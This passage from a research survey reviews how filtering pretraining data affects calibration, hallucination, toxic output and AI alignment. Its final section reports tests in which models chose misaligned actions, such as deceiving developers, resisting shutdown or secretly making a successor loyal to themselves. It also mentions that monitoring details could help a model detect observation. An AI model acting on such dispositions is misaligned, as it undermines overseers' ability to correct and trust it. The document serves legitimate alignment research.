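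Removing a subject leaves no training text on it to correct the model. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory needs the test questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and questions on a removed subject do not. Good calibration might still carry over from neighbouring subjects, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. Tests of older models such as BERT give some reason to doubt it. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, all five models were worse calibrated on text from an unfamiliar domain.

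Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested a case closer to that of a removed subject. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then asked about people who were not in the training text. The best a model can do for these people is to follow the overall statistics, for instance by giving each birthplace a probability equal to the share of people born there.

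The models did roughly this early in training. Once they began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. Their confidence in these answers was too high, but it was still lower than for people in the training data, so it gave some indication of which people the models had learned about.

The strangers' biographies had the same form as the ones in training, whereas a removed subject may also have an unfamiliar vocabulary. But real models show a similar pattern with rare subjects. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in pretraining data, and they respond to nonexistent concepts in much the same way as rare ones.

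### Facts mentioned only once

A theoretical argument links invented answers to how often facts appear in training. Kalai and Vempala first made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It goes roughly as follows:

1. Any language model can serve as a classifier of true and false statements. It counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off.
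2. A calibrated model that rarely generates false statements must be good at this classification. Its rate of generated errors is at least about twice its rate of classification errors.
3. Some facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If a birthday never appeared in training, no classifier can tell the right date from the wrong ones.
4. The share of training statements whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of how likely the next statement is to concern a fact that has not appeared at all. Alan Turing devised this estimate.

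A model that has seen many facts only once has therefore probably missed many others, and the errors come mainly from the ones it missed. With sr for the single-mention rate and N for the number of training examples, the error rate of a base model satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point.

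The third term matters much more. At N = 1,000 it is about 2.4, or 240%, so the formula's lower bound is negative and tells us nothing, because an error rate can't be below zero. The term falls to 20% at about 300,000 examples and to about 0.5% at a billion. The older version has a similar problem in the opposite direction. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable different facts are.

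The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, that this answer can be written in only one way, and that it is chosen at random, independently of the others. The training data must contain no errors, and the test questions must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates if the data contains mistakes or users ask different kinds of questions. The error rate could be lower than the single-mention rate for facts that follow a pattern, because a model might, for example, guess what a drug does from its name.

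Finally, δ has to be small. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated in this sense. Post-training can therefore reduce invented answers by making calibration worse, so they are not inevitable after it.

### What removing a source does to the rate

None of these papers studied source removal, so this example is an inference from the theorem. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements, and 200 of them are the only mention of their fact, a single-mention rate of 20%. A filter then removes a source with 300 statements, three for each of 100 facts, and each of these facts appears once elsewhere in the corpus. Those 100 facts now have a single mention, so the rate rises to 300 out of 700, or 43%.

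At this size the theorem gives no bound. If every number were a million times larger and the facts were like birthdays, removing the source would raise the lower bound on errors from about 19% to about 42%, minus any miscalibration. The source contained no unique facts, but without it the model would have far less repetition to learn from.

Removal can also lower the rate. If the dropped source had instead held the 200 facts that appeared once, the rate would fall from 20% to zero, although the model would know 200 fewer facts. The bound would look better only because it assumes nobody asks about the missing facts. For the same reason, it can't predict what a model does when asked about a subject with no training text left. The argument applies best to partial removal, where a threshold drops the specialist sites and leaves scattered mentions on general ones.

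Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between single mentions and errors by varying how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the single-mention rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose.

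They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with single-mention rates between 15.5% and 99.8%, and again found fewer false statements at lower rates. These experiments kept the amount of training text fixed and did not filter pretraining data. Dropping a source changes both how often facts are repeated and how much text there is, unless the developer replaces what was lost.

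Miao and Kearns also found that repeating a few examples could reduce false statements while making calibration worse. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, repetition reduced false statements only when it came first, and by 8% to 10%. A developer who tests a filtered model should therefore measure both calibration and false statements.

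### What filtered models answer

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of pretraining text by document or by token, and published their largest models' answers to five health questions. None of the 15 answers from filtered models includes "I don't know" or anything like it. One token-filtered model's answer to whether lung cancer can be cured was yes, with advice to clean the lungs regularly and keep them out of sunlight. An answer from another token-filtered model described a blood clot in an artery as a type of infection.

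In a larger set of answers graded by a language model, those from token-filtered models were also three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. Some were repetitive nonsense that no reader would believe. Document filtering damaged answers less, which could make the resulting errors harder to notice. For example, the document-filtered model correctly listed blood thinners as a treatment for the clot, but also recommended blood pressure monitoring as a form of physical therapy.

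These answers show that the models made things up, but not how confident they were. A model can write a fluent sentence while giving each word a low probability. The models had also just had chat training on 460,000 examples, which may have taught them to write in the style of a helpful answer even when they lacked the knowledge to give one.

Ordinary post-training can reinforce the habit of guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

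"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the average score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A well-calibrated model would nearly always decline to answer questions on a removed subject under this rule.

### Teaching a filtered model to decline

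A developer can also train a model to decline questions on a particular subject, which requires the model to recognise them. To test whether models can recognise a subject that was filtered out of their training data, Rathi and Radford first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

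They then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to give a one-sentence refusal to health questions and a normal answer to general requests. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing more general requests. The model trained with token masking, which could still read medical words, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

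Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learned to separate text they had been trained on from text they had not. This is easier than recognising medicine as a subject, and it is enough for a refusal. Another probe test supports this explanation. Token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them. A developer might therefore have trouble getting a model to answer questions about one removed subject and refuse questions about another.

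The explanation would also help account for the poor result with document filtering. That filter kept some medical text and deleted some ordinary text, so the split between seen and unseen text did not match the split between general and medical questions. A source-level threshold would make the mismatch worse, because it keeps flagged pages on general sites and drops harmless pages on specialist ones. Refusal training might then miss some questions about the removed subject and spread to questions outside it.

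That prediction is uncertain because nobody has tested it with a source-level filter. Document filtering caused fewer wrong refusals when Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the result also depends on how the models are trained to refuse. They repeated the refusal training three times, but on the same pretrained models. The shortcut of separating seen from unseen material is also less likely to work for toxic requests, which mostly use familiar words.

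Another option is to use the model's own uncertainty. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes measuring a model's confidence in its answers to a set of training questions, then fine-tuning it to reply "I'm not sure" wherever confidence was low. This needs no labels for right and wrong answers, and it would cover subjects the developer didn't realise the filter had removed. But it works only if the model is less confident on those subjects. Zucchet and colleagues' models suggest it often would be, though perhaps not by enough to avoid many confident errors.

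### The missing measurement

Very few studies have directly measured calibration after filtering or pruning pretraining text. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) compared Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training, but all were trained on the same data. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) added labels to artificial pretraining text generated from formal grammars, without removing any text, and found no significant difference in expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) pruned training examples to improve calibration, but not for language models.

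Models trained only on old text offer indirect evidence, because everything after their cut-off date is a removed subject. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that events after the cut-off were harder to predict. The models may have spread their probability over many possible events, which would be well-calibrated ignorance, or concentrated it on the wrong ones.

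*Chronologic* (2026) used Brier scores, which depend on both accuracy and calibration, to compare models on questions about the past. A model trained on text from before 1931 scored best when the test used the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. This shows the benefit of suitable training text, but the models differed in many other ways, and the questions were on subjects the old text covered.

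*Pythia* (2023) describes released models suited to a first test, with one set trained on the Pile and a matching set trained on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Deduplication should raise the single-mention rate, much as dropping a source of repeated facts would. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the deduplicated corpus has about 207 billion tokens and training used about 300 billion, so those models read their corpus about 1.45 times (*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, 2026).

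A proper experiment would train models from scratch on the same number of tokens, with no filter and with source-level thresholds of, say, 20%, 10% and 3%. It would need two controls: a document-level filter that uses the same flags, and a filter that removes randomly chosen sites with as much text in total as the source-level filter removes. Each version would need several training runs, since differences in calibration between models can be small.

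The researchers would then ask at least 1,000 questions each about the removed subject, a neighbouring one and an unrelated one, both before and after post-training. They should report average confidence minus accuracy as well as ECE, because ECE is the same for a model 20 points too confident and one 20 points too cautious. Letting the models decline to answer in some runs would show whether they do so. If confidence on the removed subject fell along with accuracy, a developer could use low confidence to trigger a refusal. If only accuracy fell, the developer would need another way to identify the questions the model can't answer.

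## Toxic text: producing it and recognising it

A developer who filters out toxic text usually wants a model that seldom produces insults and threats. The model should still recognise them, so that it can help moderate a forum or decline a request to write abuse. These aims can conflict because a model learns both to produce abuse and to recognise it from the same text.

### Five cut-offs on one corpus

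The most detailed measurements come from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, whose toxicity filters removed individual documents. The researchers scored each document in C4 with Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus and five more on only the documents that scored below a given cut-off, with a different cut-off for each model. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (scores under 0.06).

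To measure toxic output, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of texts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective. They added a second set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then tested it on new examples. The table gives changes relative to the unfiltered model.

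| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering reduced both toxic output and the ability to recognise toxic text, but the loss in recognition was much smaller. At the 0.5 cut-off, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Most of the loss in recognition came with the last step, to 0.3, and most of that came from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to be hard for classifiers. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, which contains subtler statements about minorities, it fell only from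 91.1 to 90.2.

A shortage of text doesn't explain the loss of recognition, because a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. That filter also raised toxic output by 9.6%. C4's old word list did worse than the classifier. It removed nearly as much text as the classifier did at the 0.5 cut-off and lowered recognition by the same 1.8%, but it reduced toxic output by only 25.6%.

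The fall in toxic output is harder to interpret, because the same classifier, Perspective, both filtered the training documents and scored the models' output. Abuse that Perspective misses would stay in the training text and go uncounted in the results. Each row also comes from a single pretraining run, although the same filters on the Pile gave a similar pattern with smaller changes. There, the 0.3 cut-off reduced toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%.

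Even with the strictest filter, a cut-off of 0.3, the model produced toxic output at least once in 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts and about 20% of harmless ones. The researchers advise developers to prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards.

### Dropping groups of sources

The study's experiments that removed whole groups of sources from the Pile are closer to source-level filtering, though the groups are far broader than individual websites. Removing books, 7% of the corpus, lowered toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%. Removing pages linked from popular Reddit posts, also 7% of the corpus, lowered toxic output by 5.2% and recognition by 1.5%.

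Document-level filtering achieved more on the same corpus while deleting less. A cut-off of 0.9 removed 2.6% of the Pile, lowered toxic output by 9.2%, and lowered recognition of toxic text by 0.9%. These results agree with the earlier worked example.

Removing the social group changed almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about forums because the group made up only about 1% of the corpus and its text wasn't chosen for being abusive. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%, perhaps because the remaining text was slightly more toxic on average. There was only one run per removal, so changes of this size could also be noise.

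### Adding an abusive forum

If a developer plans to suppress toxic output after pretraining, the model's initial toxicity matters less than how well the suppression works. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including more toxic text in the training data can make suppression work better.

Their argument starts from the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap, and pushing the activity along one of them also disturbs others. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

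Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v has length 1, so the value runs from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for those on the same line. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept scores at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

They tested this on a tiny network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which that minimum is 0.43. They trained it on artificial sequences and made one type scarce. The concepts in the scarce sequences were more entangled than the rest, but as those sequences became more common, the entanglement dropped sharply towards the other concepts' average of about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will represent toxicity in a way that is entangled with other concepts, and trying to suppress it will damage other abilities.

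#### What the forum text changed

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the board's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

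They then trained linear probes to separate toxic from harmless statements using the activity of single attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words. Probes on the model with 25% forum text were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the model with none. The model with forum text also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which was more useful because the suppression method acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

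That method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activity of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues tested it at three strengths, using Perspective to rate continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured side effects as loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the model that had 10% forum text in its training data.

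| Steering | Training text | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% forum | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | C4 only | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% forum | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | C4 only | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% forum | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | C4 only | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% forum | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

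Without steering, the forum text made the model more toxic, as expected. The paper's clearest result is that, with weak steering, the model trained with forum text was much less toxic than the C4 model, at almost the same loss.

Comparing the two models at the stronger settings makes the forum model look too good, because the same strength damaged it more than the C4 model. Comparing the forum model's medium setting with the C4 model's strong one is fairer, since their losses are nearly equal. The forum model then still does far better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

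With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% forum text and rose with more, though it stayed below the C4 model's level. The benefit also depended on how toxicity was suppressed. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, 10% forum text reduced toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the Toxigen score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

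Li and colleagues also attacked the models with nonsense strings optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the forum model. With 200 requests, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

#### As a test of including a source

All the added text came from one board, so the experiment is nearly a test of keeping or dropping a source. It differs from a realistic decision because no ordinary web crawl is 10% 4chan, and because the models with forum text also trained on more tokens in total. The added text also contained informal argument between people as well as abuse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of training on more forum conversation, which C4 may also lack.

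C4 also contained some toxic text, so the experiment compared a little toxic text with a lot. It can't show what happens to a model that has seen none.

The model trained with forum text is also safer only while the steering is on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and the model would then be more toxic than if the developer had excluded the forum. Steering may also need care in larger models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that the direction for toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B drew on many dimensions and changed considerably from layer to layer, so a single adjustment is unlikely to be enough.

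### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can remove harmful text but keep its subject in the training data by replacing the text with a version that explains what is wrong with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with filtering alone, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and filtered or rewrote them one at a time.

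After pretraining, every model had chat training that included refusing harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on maths problems. The problems are harmless, but further training of this kind tends to weaken refusals, so it tests whether safe behaviour lasts. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
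|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Also texts on moral education | 20.0% |

A language model did the rewriting. In one example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching was wrong.

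Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also labelling harmful text. They inserted a special marker at 5% of the positions in each harmful passage, so that the model learned to predict the marker near such text. As the model generated an answer, the system repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only in chat training left the rate at about 30%.

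They conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. The table gives that conclusion only modest support. Only the first two rows test it, and they show a five-point difference between two small models. The later rows added text written by another language model, including refusals, which directly demonstrate the behaviour the test rewards. The gains in those rows may show that models learn to refuse from examples of refusing, whether or not they have read anything harmful.

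### A follow-up on timing

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same materials and model size to study timing. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, and used safe text alone until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

With ordinary text generation and before any chat training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, and those that switched after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the additional material from the start, although average scores on general tests differed by about a point.

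This supports adding explained material, but it does not repeat the comparison between the first two rows of the earlier table, because none of the four models trained on unfiltered text. It is also not an independent replication, since several of the same researchers ran it with the same data. Sam and colleagues also found that the best time to start depended on how the model generated text. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best when the system used the markers to steer the output.

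### Knowledge and propensity

These results contrast with those of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed biothreat knowledge and the effect lasted through extensive further training. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because the behaviours require different things. Explaining a laboratory procedure requires precise facts that a model can get only from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no particular facts. On this view, filtering can provide a lasting safeguard against harmful knowledge but not against harmful propensities.

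O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, both with chat training. After up to 1,218 steps of training on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained examples of compliance, it was much more vulnerable. A few examples are enough to show a model the style of an answer, though they can't supply missing knowledge of biology. The researchers caution that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

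Filtering can change a propensity to some extent, so the hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering has no effect. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the strictest cut-off halved toxic output. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) ran a controlled test on very small models, in which removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much. Rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

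All these results fit a narrower version of the hypothesis. Filtering can lower the rate at which a model produces toxic text by default, but prompts and later training can easily raise it again. *No Safe Dose* (2026) similarly found that filtering made image generators with 1.2 and 3.6 billion parameters safer, but they still produced unsafe images when no training image was labelled unsafe. The paper attributes this mainly to the models combining elements of safe images, not to unsafe images that the labelling missed. Further training on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition. Although these results are for images, insults are also easy to assemble from harmless parts.

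The other half of the hypothesis, that knowledge can be removed because few documents contain it, also needs qualifying. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge even though most of their documents contained at least a little of it. A thorough enough filter can therefore remove knowledge that is broad and spread across many documents, though a source-level threshold still depends on the knowledge being concentrated.

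#### Familiar words in unfamiliar combinations

Rathi and Radford offer another explanation for the conflict, which concerns control after filtering. Their model trained without medical words could learn to refuse health questions by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut doesn't work for abuse, because a toxicity filter leaves most of the vocabulary in place. Many abusive words also have harmless uses, such as "pig" on farming sites and "kill" in recipes that use yeast. To spot an insult or a threat, a model has to learn how ordinary words combine, and the filter has removed many of the examples it could learn from.

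The many wrong refusals from their document-filtered model fit this account, since that filter had blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar text. Medicine is knowledge, so a simple division between knowledge and propensities would not have predicted the problem. But the familiarity of words doesn't explain why facts about biothreats returned so slowly under further training. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis better explains why it is hard to restore what a filter removed, while Rathi and Radford's better explains why the filtered model is easy to teach to refuse.

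A subject that requires precise knowledge but uses everyday words, such as, perhaps, detailed scripts for persuading someone to hand over their savings, could help show which of the two accounts is right. If Rathi and Radford are right, a model trained without such scripts would lack the details but would also be hard to train to refuse requests for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The evidence on behaviours is still limited. The main language models in the toxicity and refusal experiments described here had between 1 and 1.8 billion parameters, and a larger model may learn to recognise abuse from far fewer examples.

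### Whether to exclude a forum

None of these experiments selected forums by how much of their content was flagged, so any conclusion about source-level thresholds is an inference. The C4 results suggest that excluding only the worst forums would do little to reduce toxic output. Removing documents that scored above 0.95, about 2% of the text, had no measurable effect. Most of the reduction came from removing documents that scored between 0.3 and 0.9, about a third of the corpus. Much of that text probably comes from fiction, news and general discussion, on sites that would often have too little flagged content to reach a threshold.

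A high threshold should do correspondingly little harm to a model's ability to recognise toxic text. In the invented corpus used earlier, dropping the hate forum left 14,110 of the 20,110 unwanted documents, most of them on a general forum. A model trained on that forum also sees replies from people who object to abuse, and perhaps a moderator's explanation for deleting a post. Lowering the threshold enough to drop the general forum would remove both the abuse and the objections. It could also remove forums where minorities discuss the insults aimed at them, because classifiers often flag these discussions by mistake. The discussions are likely to be among the best examples of the difference between using an insult and reporting one.

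Instead of excluding a forum that exceeds the threshold, a developer could keep it and insert a marker in its posts, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful passages. Li and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that attach a toxicity label to every training text, with mixed results. Both methods cut toxicity on Toxigen prompts to about half the C4 model's level, but on RealToxicityPrompts one reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and the other to 30.1. Labelling a whole forum would also mark its harmless posts, which could teach the model to associate the marker with the forum's style or subject as much as with abuse.

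The threshold should also depend on why a forum was flagged. If its posts contain precise instructions that are hard to find elsewhere, excluding the whole forum may keep a model from learning them, even from posts the classifier missed. If the posts are merely abusive, the model will still learn the same words and attitudes from thousands of other sites. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for dangerous technical detail and a much higher one for abuse, and rely on later training to suppress the abuse that remains.

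## Values learned from descriptions of AI and people

Abuse is easy to spot in a model's output, but other propensities show only when the model has to make a choice, such as whether to report a mistake or hide it. A model can learn these propensities from text that describes how someone behaves, even if a toxicity classifier would flag nothing in it. Descriptions of AI systems, which range from research papers to films about murderous robots, may matter most for a model that will later act as an AI assistant.

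### How a description becomes a disposition

To predict text well, a model has to learn that a nurse and a pirate will act differently in the same situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Inferring the persona behind a text makes the next words easier to predict. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model continues it based on what it has learned about AI assistants.

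*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. Misaligned behaviours include deceiving the developers and resisting shutdown. The same model can have different alignment priors for "AI assistant" and "pirate".

A simple formula illustrates the idea, although a network doesn't literally store a list of characters. For an action a in a situation s,

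P(a | AI, s) = Σ P(c | AI) × P(a | c, s)

where the sum runs over the kinds of character c that the training text associates with AI. Suppose a model gives 30% weight to a scheming machine that lies 90% of the time, and 70% to a dutiful one that lies 20% of the time. It will then lie 41% of the time. Removing all text about AI would not bring this figure to zero, because the model would fall back on other characters it knows, such as human employees.

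If stories and warnings about dangerous AI make models more dangerous, the result is what researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Training without text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Their filter removed individual documents using two rules. The first flagged any document containing a listed term, such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models". The second flagged any document containing both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills".

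They tuned the lists to catch all 230 examples of misaligned AI in a set of labelled documents while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The final blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. To keep the amount of training the same, they replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of others, so 453.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens were distinct. Many of the most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", so the filter removed a lot of neutral writing about AI as well as depictions of misaligned AI.

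The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had a language model write 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. They asked every question in eight formats, with the two answers in both orders.

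They also trained models on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news stories, papers and film plots. Each document showed an AI in a situation like one from the article questions, choosing either the good action or the bad one and explaining why. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per article question and none for the textbook questions.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns show the same models' rates after post-training, with the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording the base models received.

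| Training text | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

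Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. Good examples lowered it further, to 9% and 6%. Bad examples raised it by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

Each mixture had only one training run, so the variation in these figures between runs is unknown. Part of the filter's effect may also come from the test format. Each question appears with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer scores 50%. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did. If it picked the first answer 60% of the time, this would raise a true rate of 31% to about 35%. Position bias of that size would explain some of the gap but not most of it.

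### What survived post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The filtered model hardly changed on the article questions and got slightly worse on the textbook ones. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank but did not close.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the instruction at the start of the conversation. When the instruction didn't mention AI, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 35% of article questions and the filtered model on 31%. Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate by six points on the article questions and by almost ten on the textbook questions. The same instruction raised the filtered model's rates by about one point or less. This would be expected if the unfiltered model had learned something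 unflattering about AI assistants that the filtered model had not. Tice and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and the differences are only a few times larger than the variation between prompt formats.

The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than both the filtered and unfiltered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found when they added an abusive forum to the training data. But models trained on the bad examples only in midtraining or later still chose the misaligned action on about 47% of article questions after post-training. Any benefit from bad examples therefore seems to depend on when they are added to training.

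The appendices to *Alignment Pretraining* contain more reasons for caution about filtering. On a personality test, the base model trained on filtered data scored higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues think this model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Post-training removed most of these differences.

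Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened in all four main models when the post-trained versions were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Neither filtering nor good examples gave consistent protection.

Further training on harmless data did less damage. After about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. An early draft reported that some models drifted back towards their base rates, but the researchers dropped that finding after a larger test.

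### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

Once a model had good examples, filtering added little. After post-training and with the AI instruction, the rate on article questions was 12.4% without the filter and 10.6% with it. Without the instruction, it was 13.2% without the filter and 15.6% with it. Tice and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't justify the work of filtering a large corpus or the risk of losing useful text. They make an exception for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

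Good examples worked well only when they were specific. The researchers added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories helped much less than the synthetic documents. One explanation is that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Another is that the synthetic documents closely resembled the test questions, so training on them prepared the model for those questions in particular.

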